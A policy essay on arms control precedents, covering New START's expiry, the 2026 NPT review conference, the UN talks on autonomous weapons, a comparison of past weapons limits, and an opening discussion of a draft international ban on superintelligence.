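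In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months while the two sides talked. After the six months, Aleshin reported that there was no dialogue and that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

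Both countries could now expand without building any new warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many they could add from storage:

| Where | Extra American warheads | Extra Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 |
| Submarines | 400–500 realistically, 800–900 at most | 200–300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds |

Crews could load the bombers within days or weeks, but loading the submarines would take many months. Filling every missile would also leave commanders with less choice about how many warheads to fire. The federation thinks a full expansion, which could nearly double both deployed forces, is highly unlikely.

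It also says, not quite correctly, that this is the first time since 1972 without a treaty cap on strategic nuclear weapons. The SALT I limits on missiles expired in 1977, and the next treaty, SALT II, never took effect because the US Senate did not ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both sides still kept roughly to these limits until 1986, and the next binding cap on long-range forces took effect only in 1994. Restraint can therefore outlast a treaty, though the two governments were negotiating for much of the 1970s and 1980s.

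### The 2026 review conference

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, less than three months after New START expired. They failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. They had failed in 2015 over a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East, and in 2022 over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

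In 2026 the main obstacle to consensus was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the text forward because there was no consensus.

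Other parties besides Iran would also have been disappointed. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for resisting serious talks about disarmament. The five powers disagreed about each other's arsenals but worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The final version no longer mentioned a successor to New START, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, or a halt to making material for bombs.

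The failure did not change anyone's legal obligations, as the United Nations disarmament chief pointed out. The attacks on Iran may do more harm. Two nuclear-armed states bombed Iran's enrichment plants while the plants were under the agency's safeguards. Iran had enriched uranium far beyond what its power stations needed, and inspectors had found it in breach of its safeguards agreement, so other members need not expect the same treatment. But a government deciding whether to admit inspectors now has a reason to ask who else will use their findings. The attackers also had their own intelligence, so it is hard to know how much the inspectors' reports helped them.

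### Which conditions changed

A cap between two countries is harder to keep when a third is catching up. China had around 600 warheads in 2025, roughly twice as many as five years earlier but still far fewer than the United States or Russia. American officials want limits that include China. China refuses because its arsenal is smaller, a position similar to the Soviet Union's in 1964. The Soviet Union accepted a cap once it had roughly caught up, and if China waits until it has done the same, a three-way treaty is a long way off. Equal limits for all three would still leave American planners worried about facing Russia and China together.

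Missile defence has also become a problem again. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. Russia had said this would justify leaving the 1991 START treaty, but it stayed in and negotiated a further agreement. Missile defences at the time were too small to stop a large Russian attack. Golden Dome, Trump's plan for a shield that includes interceptors in space, is much more ambitious. It may never work, but Russian and Chinese planners have the same reason to prepare for it as American and Soviet planners had to prepare for each other's defences in the 1960s. The federation suggests the United States could offer to limit the plan in return for Chinese concessions.

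The war in Ukraine ended the practice of keeping nuclear talks separate from other disputes. Russia made its return to New START conditional on the United States ending its support for Ukraine, and China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. War does not always have this effect. President Richard Nixon signed SALT I in Moscow less than three weeks after he ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours. The Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam, but it and the United States both wanted the agreement enough to sign it despite the war.

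Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and repeated that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so the stigma against using them seems to have lasted much better than the limits on having them.

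A cap is no harder to implement technically than it was in 1972. A number is still a clear limit, and satellites have improved. Analysts at the federation have proposed a treaty verified by satellites and similar tools, since none of the three governments is likely to admit the others' inspectors soon. Such a treaty could limit silos, submarines and bombers, but it would have trouble limiting the warheads inside each missile, which became the focus of competition after SALT I.

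## Autonomous weapons

In April 2013, human rights groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London to seek a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons. These are most commonly defined as weapons that, once switched on, select and attack targets without human intervention. Members of the 1980 convention on conventional weapons, which had produced the laser protocol, began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later set up a group of government experts. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. By November 2026, the convention's members still had not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

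The talks on autonomous weapons have lasted longer and involved more governments than any other attempt to put binding limits on military AI. The governments still disagree about which weapons they are discussing, which was a much smaller problem in the talks on gas, mines and battleships.

### Which weapons count

Three weapons already in service show why a definition is hard to write.

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that has protected American warships since 1980. In automatic mode it detects an incoming missile, assesses whether it is a threat and fires, because a sailor might react too slowly. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, circles over an area for hours and dives onto any enemy radar whose signal it recognises. The person who launches it does not know which radar it will hit, or when. A third example is a small attack drone of a kind now common in Ukraine. Its pilot steers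 by video and marks a target. If jamming then cuts the link, software tracks the target and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres.

The International Committee of the Red Cross calls a weapon autonomous if its own sensors trigger the attack when something fits a general target profile, so the user does not choose the specific target or the exact time. The convention's expert group settled on a similar description in September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), it covers systems that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention and may cause death, but excludes attacks in which a person decides the specific target and the timing.

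Other definitions are much narrower. In 2011, British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that understand higher-level intent. A 2018 Chinese paper listed five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts, that it kills indiscriminately, and that it learns to do more than people expected.

| Weapon | Red Cross | Expert group, 2026 | Britain, 2011 | China, 2018 |
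|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Included | Probably included | Excluded | Excluded |
| Harpy | Included | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| Drone finishing an attack on the target its pilot marked | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| The same drone, if it can pick a new target by itself | Included | Included | Excluded | Excluded |

The expert group's definition only "probably" includes the Phalanx, because the missiles it shoots down have nobody aboard to kill. But the gun can also hit aircraft. In 1996 the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American plane during an exercise, though both crew members survived.

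The drone is the hardest case in practice because a software update could move it from the third row to the fourth without changing anything an inspector could see from outside. Even in the third row, the pilot cannot call off the attack if a civilian walks up to the target after the link fails.

A government that uses the Chinese definition can support a ban without giving up anything its army is likely to want. The British definition once had the same effect, because no machine in 2011 understood anyone's intent. AI has since improved so much that a weapon meeting the British definition is no longer far-fetched.

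### Prohibit some, regulate the rest

Most governments that want a treaty now favour a two-tier one that would ban some autonomous weapons and set rules for using the others. They have stopped asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons, partly because it would take away ship defences that navies have relied on for decades.

The Red Cross proposed the best-known version in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which armies could use them. It would also require that a person be able to supervise these weapons and intervene. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the head of the Red Cross repeated the call for both bans in a joint appeal in August 2026 (Kampmark, 2026, *Autonomous Weapons and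 Killer Robots*).

Under this scheme, navies could keep the Phalanx. Armies could probably keep the Harpy too, since it attacks radars, but they could use it only for a limited time and in a limited area. The jammed drone could legally pursue the vehicle its pilot had marked, but not search for soldiers.

The ban on targeting people is the clearest part of the proposal, but it would still allow a weapon that targets tanks and kills the people inside them, much as a legal anti-vehicle mine does. Unpredictability is a matter of degree, so it doesn't clearly separate banned weapons from permitted ones.

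The expert group included neither ban in its September report. It asked states to keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit the targets, duration and area of operations, and make it possible to stop the weapons where feasible. It also asked them to guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too much, and affirmed that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The Red Cross complained that the group had mostly restated general principles of existing law. According to 日本時事新聞, the Red Cross also said that a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was not in the final text.

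Either tier would be hard to verify. In a 2023 paper for the Singapore research school RSIS, the arms control expert Simon Cleobury points out that checking how an army uses AI differs from checking something tangible. Vaynman and Volpe put drones in their "dead zone" for the same reason. An inspector could count Harpies, but would have to read a drone's code to know whether it can choose targets.

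### Lessons from the wrong weapons

A few years after the talks began, Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, tested these weapons against his own list of features that make states accept or resist regulation. He found some of each, but concluded that the features favoring resistance were stronger, mostly because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. He thought states were unlikely to agree soon to a pre-emptive ban, or to a specific regulation that many of them would ratify. His prediction has held for ten years. However, uncertainty about a weapon's value does not always work against a ban.

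In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer blamed part of the trouble on the campaign, which they argued had copied methods better suited to the earlier campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, not a distinct object like a landmine, so states cannot simply put "killer robots" on a list of banned weapons. Campaigners also borrowed the argument that the weapon cannot tell civilians from soldiers. That will always be true of landmines, but software may get better at telling them apart.

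Rosert and Sauer recommended that campaigners ask for a positive duty to keep weapons under human control. They also wanted more emphasis on human dignity, because the objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill does not depend on how often the machine makes mistakes.

Campaigners have since adopted much of this advice. Stop Killer Robots now asks for a mixture of bans and duties, including a duty of human control. Campaigners can also reply that the simple slogan helped get an obscure technical subject onto the UN's agenda. Treaty negotiations can also start without an agreed definition. Negotiators on cluster munitions settled theirs during the treaty talks, and in Geneva in November 2026 seven states likewise said that the remaining disputes belonged in a negotiation rather than further discussion.

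Rosert and Sauer were probably right that the landmine campaign was a poor model for autonomous weapons, but a better campaign might not have changed much. A duty of human control describes the problem more accurately than a ban on killer robots, but it is less clear. For example, it leaves open how long an officer must look at a target before the decision counts as human. Unlike the Red Cross study of landmines, the dignity argument gives a defence ministry no military reason to agree.

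### What the fighting taught

When Watts wrote, most arguments about autonomous weapons concerned the future. The war in Ukraine has since given armies a practical reason to want them. Both sides jam radio links heavily, and a drone that loses its link usually misses. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that self-steering drones hit their targets about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for manually controlled ones. These figures are rough, and manufacturers have a commercial incentive to overstate performance, but even a much smaller improvement would interest an army short of pilots.

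However, most of that gain comes from drones steering themselves, not from choosing their own targets. A drone that finishes an attack its pilot began is outside the expert group's definition, so states could keep much of the benefit under a treaty that used that definition. Drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which Russia and Ukraine both use, are also a partial substitute. Jammers cannot affect the fibre, so a pilot stays in control to the end, but the fibre can snag, and its weight and length limit the drone. Weapons that choose their own targets would have the further advantage that one soldier could launch dozens of them.

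It is less clear how often armies have used such weapons. UN investigators reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions had been used to hunt down retreating fighters in Libya and could attack without a data link. The investigators did not establish that the munitions had selected their own targets. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread.

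The largest use of AI in targeting so far also mostly falls outside the definition. Israel and the United States have used AI systems to help find targets for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarising Guardian reporting. The US military reportedly aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. Under the definition, a weapon is not autonomous if a person approves each strike, even if that person has only seconds to check the software's recommendation.

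Battlefield experience has not pushed every government in the same direction. In 2023 the United States voted for a UN resolution that mainly requested governments' views on autonomous weapons, and in October 2026 it voted against one that called for negotiations. The later resolution went further and the administration had changed, so the war in Ukraine explains at most part of the shift. Russia opposed new law before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Bot Mutiny lists Ukraine, which perhaps has the strongest need for these weapons, among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one.

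### Geneva, November 2026

The convention's 128 members met for their Seventh Review Conference on 16 November 2026. They had several proposals for what the expert group should do next, which 日本時事新聞 compares with the decision they adopted:

| Proposal | What the group would produce | Deadline | Days of talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
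| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| **Adopted** | An instrument whose legal nature is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that states could update a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It also said that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

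About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Halfway through the week of the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Smaller counts from before the conference measure different kinds of support. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that 50 states signed a call in October for a strict negotiating mandate, and that the Red Cross said more than 70 supported starting negotiations.

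Reuters named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Other governments' positions were less clear. France and Germany signed the October call, but the Guardian later listed them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement. China expressed some willingness to accept a protocol but had abstained in the October UN vote.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and members never adopted one. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while the American delegates were looking for a text that everyone could accept.

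On the last night, supporters of a treaty made a series of concessions. Løvold, who works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, followed the drafts. A "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the presumption was dropped. At about 2 a.m. the draft still contained a promise to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 that phrase had been removed and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

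The final decision requires the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement those laws. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development. The 2028 deadline is for the group's report, not for any rules to take effect. The report will recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. Any member of the group can block that recommendation, and a protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

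The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the talks, called the decision a significant step forward. There was some progress, because the group's previous task, set in 2023, was to collect elements for an instrument, and now it has to write one. But after more than twelve years of talks, no government has had to give up anything.

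### What the veto explains

Under the two-thirds rule used in the landmine talks, the conference could have started negotiations, since 98 states are 77 per cent of 128. The UN General Assembly does decide by majority. On 29 October its disarmament committee called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against.

Under the consensus rule, objections from Russia and the United States were enough to keep the conference from starting treaty talks. Both governments objected in large part because autonomous weapons are militarily valuable. The same rule did not stop the convention from adopting the laser protocol in 1995, because by then no member cared enough about blinding lasers to block it.

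Cleobury treats the major powers' unwillingness and the consensus rule as separate barriers, and warns that removing the consensus rule may not make the major powers more willing. If supporters moved the talks elsewhere, as they did with landmines, they would probably get a stronger treaty that none of the key states joined. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials still think states should consider moving the talks.

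Russia's behaviour suggests that such a treaty might have some effect. A protocol would not bind Russia unless it joined, so it could have let the others negotiate and stayed out, but it spent a week obstructing them. Perhaps it feared the stigma a treaty creates, which influenced American policy on landmines for years, though it may simply have objected to any new law under a convention it belongs to.

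The veto also makes support for a treaty hard to measure. A government risks little by backing binding rules that it expects Russia to block, much as American negotiators in the Cold War proposed inspections they expected the Soviet Union to refuse. Some of the 98 states would surely sign. But the states nearest Russia have just left the mine ban because Russia was not in it, and they would have at least as much reason to avoid a treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia had refused to join.

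## What the six cases have in common and where they differ

Several of the six cases include more than one limit, and the table rates each limit separately because the results often differed. The cap on battleships, for example, did much better than the rules for submarines and bombers. Military value here means what governments thought a weapon was worth when they accepted or refused the limit, which often differed from what later events showed.

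| Limit | Military value | Bright line | Possessors | Could others check? | Stigma | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, ban (1995) | Low | Mostly clear | Many potential | Poorly | High | No proven violation |
| Gas, ban on use (1925) | Moderate | Clear | Several | Yes, use was usually noticed | High | Mostly held between armies that both had gas |
| Chemical weapons, ban (1993) | Low to moderate | Mostly clear | Eight declared | Yes, with inspectors | High | Declared stocks destroyed; Syria cheated |
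| Biological weapons, ban (1972) | Low | Clear in principle | Many potential | Poorly | High | Survived huge Soviet cheating |
| Landmines and cluster munitions, bans (1997, 2008) | Moderate | Precise but detailed | Many | Partly | High | Most members complied; five left |
| Battleships, cap (1922) | High | Clear | Five | Yes, without inspectors | None | Held until Japan left |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, rule of use | High | Complicated | Several | Yes | Moderate | Collapsed |
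| Bombing of cities, rule of use | High | Vague | Several | Yes | High | Collapsed |
| Nuclear weapons, ban for all (1946) | Very high | Clear | One, with another close behind | Only with intrusive controls | High | Never agreed |
| Nuclear weapons, ban for most states (1968) | Mixed | Clear | Few | Mostly | High | Mostly held |
| Superpower missiles and warheads, caps (from 1972) | High, but falling with each extra weapon | Clear | Two | Yes | Little effect | Mostly held; last cap expired in 2026 |
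| Missile defences, cap (1972) | Uncertain | Mostly clear | Two | Yes, by satellite | None | Held until the United States left |
| Intermediate-range missiles, ban (1987) | Fairly high | Clear | Two | Yes, with inspectors | Little effect | Held for decades, then collapsed |
| Autonomous weapons | High and rising | Vague | Many | Poorly | Moderate | No binding limit |

Some of these ratings are disputable:

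- Lasers have a "mostly clear" line because the exemption for optics confuses an otherwise simple rule.
- Gas has "moderate" value because officials in 1939 saw some promise in it, although Watts thinks it was never effective enough to matter.
- Biological weapons have "low" value for countries with nuclear weapons, but the Soviet government evidently disagreed.
- Landmines and cluster munitions share a rating of "moderate", although many generals found mines easier to replace.
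- Battleships rate "high" because most admirals thought so, though some politicians already called them obsolete.
- City bombing rates "high" because air forces expected it to break civilian morale, which it did not.
- The 1968 treaty rates "mixed" because a bomb would help almost any threatened country, but many members had a nuclear-armed protector or no enemy to deter.
- Intermediate-range missiles rate only "fairly high" because other weapons could reach many of the same targets.
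- Autonomous weapons rate "high and rising" partly on expectations, since most of the gain so far comes from drones that only steer themselves.

### How each condition fares

States have limited weapons they value highly, but mostly through caps or through bans that applied to other states. The 1987 missile ban comes closest to an exception. A weapon's value therefore seems to affect what kind of limit states accept more than whether they accept one. In each successful case, the parties got something in return, such as an ally's protection or matching limits on a rival.

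No vague rule restrained a highly valued weapon for long. New START's counting rules were complicated but not vague, and they worked well because both sides knew what counted. The nuclear powers' vague promise to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith has lasted since 1970, but partly because nobody can say exactly what would break it.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest that complete bans on aircraft and submarines might have succeeded where rules about their use failed, but weaker navies needed submarines too much to accept the ban Britain proposed. States adopted a complicated rule partly because submarines were valuable, so the rule's failure is weaker evidence for the importance of clarity than it seems.

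Limits with many possessors have held when the weapon was not very valuable. Most countries that had landmines gave them up and kept their promise, even though China did not join the ban. Finland left because it feared Russia, which had not joined either. The number of possessors therefore matters most when one holdout can endanger the others. Every limit in the table that restrained possessors of a highly valued weapon for a decade or more had five parties or fewer.

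Limits without inspections have often held too. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), most observers think the United States and the Soviet Union largely complied with their nuclear treaties, even though satellites did most of the checking at first. The paper also reports no clear violations of the nuclear test bans, which states monitor mostly with sensors. But battleships, missile silos and nuclear explosions can be detected from outside, unlike germs. A limit without inspectors seems to work only if other states can observe the weapon from a distance or can tolerate a cheat having it.

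It is harder to say whether stigma works without reciprocity. States repeatedly used gas against people who could not retaliate with it. An army that seems to give up a weapon because of stigma may be doing so because it fears retaliation. In the First World War, for example, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught with one.

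The best evidence that stigma restrains states comes from nuclear weapons. The United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan accepted defeat by enemies that had no nuclear weapons, without using their own. They had other reasons for restraint, including a lack of suitable targets and worry about how other powers would react, but stigma probably contributed. Stigma has restrained use much better than possession, since none of the nine nuclear-armed states has disarmed because of it.

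### Weapons without a substitute

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear example of major powers agreeing to verifiable limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Smaller countries have given up such technology, but they could rely on a major power to protect them, an option major powers don't have.

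Emery-Xu and colleagues consider three possible counterexamples. They dismiss the biological weapons ban because nuclear weapons served the same purpose better. The Outer Space Treaty banned putting nuclear weapons in orbit, but few people thought they would be useful there. It also limited deployment, which is easier to observe than development and easier to respond to if someone cheats. They treat the treaty on missile defences as another limit on deployment, in this case of a technology that did not yet work well.

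The claim about missile defences is not quite right, because the treaty prohibited developing and testing some types, such as space-based defences, as well as deploying them. But this does not refute the main claim, because each superpower could still protect itself by threatening to retaliate.

The ban on intermediate-range missiles is a better test, because both countries destroyed weapons that worked and let each other's inspectors into sensitive places. These inspections contradict Emery-Xu and colleagues' claim that great powers have not submitted to invasive monitoring, and their own appendix lists them. For New START, which also had inspections, the appendix lists only national technical means. However, long-range missiles, ship-launched missiles and aircraft could serve many of the same purposes as the banned missiles, so this case does not refute the claim about substitutes either.

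Battleships are the hardest case for them. In 1921 most admirals thought nothing could replace the battleship. The Washington treaty still stopped Britain and Japan from building planned ships with 18-inch guns, which would have been more powerful than anything afloat, and it held the technology back for over a decade. But every navy kept a large battle fleet, and the ships it kept could do much of the work of the ones it cancelled. The treaty is a precedent for stopping a powerful weapon from becoming more powerful, but not for giving one up.

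The claim therefore stands, with two reservations. First, almost any weapon has some substitute in hindsight, so a fair test has to be based on what governments believed at the time. Second, states have rarely tried to ban a weapon they could not replace. The Baruch Plan was the most serious attempt, but one failure does not show that such a ban is impossible, and Emery-Xu and colleagues do not claim that it is.

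### More treaties, and what states would have done anyway

Fourteen limits are not many for testing five conditions, and they are not independent. The same two governments negotiated three of them. Scharre and Lamberth also think that one success makes another more likely, as when the landmine ban probably helped produce the ban on cluster munitions. The table also leaves out limits that nobody proposed because they looked hopeless.

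A larger sample comes from a database of arms control agreements at Uppsala University, described in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. About 60 researchers, students and arms control professionals worked with its data for two days in April 2026. In one of the resulting analyses, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight they have:

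- an independent body can check compliance;
- states report on themselves, but nobody checks;
- states can raise concerns, but no binding procedure follows;
- there is no oversight at all.

The largest group of agreements, nearly 40 per cent, has no oversight. States reached 17 new agreements with independent checks in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

According to one of the article's headings, 40 per cent of regulated weapons have no oversight, but the figure is a share of agreements, so a minor agreement counts as much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The article also gives the SALT talks as an example of independent inspection, although SALT relied on satellites. Still, the broad finding seems sound, since 20 of the 42 agreements in Emery-Xu and colleagues' appendix have no provision for verification. Wan and colleagues plausibly infer that agreements without enforcement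 are fragile, but they have not shown that these agreements fail more often than others.

Even a perfect record of compliance would not prove that treaties work, because states can sign treaties that require little of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, imagine a school board member who decides that rehearsals are useless because her district's orchestras, which have cut them, make no more mistakes at concerts than those in a district that still rehearses. But her orchestras may have chosen easier music.

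Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states depart a long way from what they would have done without it. They give the example of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each is tempted to cheat while the other cuts, and this temptation grows faster than the benefits as the cuts get larger. In their example, a threat to suspend cooperation for two rounds is enough to support a 5 per cent cut, but even a threat to end cooperation forever supports a cut of only about 37 per cent. The numbers depend on the payoffs they chose, but the general point is that deeper agreements need stronger punishments.

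They find few arms treaties before the end of the Cold War that held states far below what they would have built anyway. SALT I froze the number of American long-range land-based launchers when the United States was not building any. SALT II would have allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The 1987 missile ban and the 1991 START treaty went much further, but Soviet politics had changed so much that nobody can say what the Soviet Union would have built without them.

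Downs and colleagues also point out that the ambitious Washington treaty had unusually many violations. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons instead of the permitted 33,000, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser were each about 20 per cent heavier than announced. Downs and colleagues wrongly count the Yamato, which Japan began building after the treaty expired, but the actual violations still support their argument.

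This objection makes high compliance much less impressive. It weakens the five conditions less, because they are mainly meant to explain which limits states will accept, and a government that accepts only easy limits still shows which limits it finds easy. The objection is a problem for anyone who uses the record of shallow treaties to predict how a deep one would fare.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* lists 13 statistical studies of whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty reduces proliferation. Six found an association between the treaty and less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Most of these studies cannot separate the treaty's effect from its members' existing lack of interest in a bomb.

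Fuhrmann and Lupu compared countries that had ratified the treaty with countries that had not but looked equally likely to have done so in a given year. They estimated the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members. Governments that want a bomb have good reason to hide it, so the comparison may miss the factor that matters most. But they calculated that hidden factors would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far.

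The evidence on treaties in general is less encouraging. A review of 224 studies found that most treaties outside trade and finance failed to have their intended effects. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to help, which fits the argument about depth.

### Hindsight, and stigma that lowers value

Scholars can easily call a weapon useless once armies have abandoned it. Opinions from the time help, but they can be biased too, because officials may understate what a weapon can do if they want a treaty or exaggerate it if they oppose one. Spending is often a better guide than what officials said. Japan spent heavily on its navy before the Washington treaty, so it is hard to argue that the treaty succeeded because nobody cared about warships.

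Another problem is that stigma can reduce a weapon's military value. Armies that shunned gas had less use for it, for example, and Latvia developed alternatives to landmines after giving them up. Low value can therefore result from a limit as well as lead to one, and a weapon that looks indispensable today may not remain so.

This is partly true, but the examples involve weapons that already had partial substitutes. After 80 years of stigma, the governments that have nuclear weapons still consider them essential. Stigma may be able to make a moderately useful weapon dispensable, but the cases do not show that it can do the same to a very valuable one.

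### Whether rivals' aims matter more

All of this assumes that a weapon's traits strongly affect whether states limit it. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, the former US defence official Trachtenberg (2025) argues that states' political aims determine whether they accept limits. He thinks the United States wants to preserve the international order, while Russia and China want to overturn it. Because Russia and China build weapons to serve that goal, he argues, they will not accept meaningful limits. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's paradox that arms control works best when countries need it least. The United States could easily reach an agreement with Britain, for example, but has no reason to want one.

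Trachtenberg's main historical example is the 1972 treaty on missile defences. American officials hoped it would persuade the Soviet Union that it did not need a larger offensive force, but the Soviet Union then carried out its greatest build-up of large missiles. He also cites Soviet and Russian cheating on other treaties. The 1972 example shows that the Americans misjudged Soviet aims, but the limits on defences mostly held for 30 years. The United States was also adding long-range warheads at the time.

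Rivals can sign the same treaty for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons for negotiating: to disarm, to make war less likely through stability, and to gain an advantage. It argues that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the 1972 treaty. Rivals also reached a deal at the Washington conference, where each thought it would do worse in an unrestricted arms race.

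The best evidence against Trachtenberg is that in 1979 the superpowers agreed on long-range missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons. Their general aims were the same in both talks and so cannot explain the difference. But the superpowers also failed to agree on intermediate-range missiles in 1983 and succeeded in 1987. By then, Soviet politics had changed much more than the missiles had. Political aims seem to mainly influence when rivals will negotiate, while a weapon's traits mainly influence what they can then agree to limit.

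*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) explains the timing more usefully. Rivals become interested in a deal when having no deal looks dangerous or expensive, as it did after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Even then, each may hesitate to propose talks, because if a government seems eager, the other side may demand concessions on something else. In early 2024 Weisiger saw no recent shock comparable to the Cuban crisis. He also thought a new one might not help, since a nuclear crisis over Ukraine might convince Russian leaders that nuclear threats work.

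## A ban on superintelligence: the line, the parties and the checks

The most complete text of a ban on superintelligence comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with today's methods could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty with a commentary. It proposes that states halt progress towards superintelligence until they can build it safely, which might take decades. The researchers admit that governments are not yet willing to sign, and they call their numbers guesses that need more study.

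### What the draft forbids

Members promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means" and to stop anyone in their territory from doing so. Nobody knows how much more progress would produce it, so they also promise not to allow work that materially advances towards it. They can keep using the AI models they already have. In effect, the draft combines a ban on superintelligence with a cap on the size of new models.

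A member state may not exceed the training limits itself or let anyone else exceed them, so an army or an intelligence agency would have the same limits as OpenAI. The article on training allows exceptions for activities such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medicine, but it does not list military work. The head of the treaty's technical body could add other activities that seem safe, unless the United States or China objected. The draft offers less intrusive inspections, but not higher limits, for sites that matter to national security. Intelligence agencies would help enforce the treaty by looking for hidden chips and secret projects.

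### A line that nobody can see in advance

The draft defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Elsewhere, Scher and colleagues use the more common definition, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The two definitions might not cover the same systems, because an AI could meet the draft's definition while still being worse than humans at some tasks.

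Both definitions depend on what the AI can do, which is much harder to check than the length of a battleship or the number of missile silos. The negotiators who banned blinding lasers knew what a laser did to an eye, but superintelligence does not exist yet, and developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before they train it.

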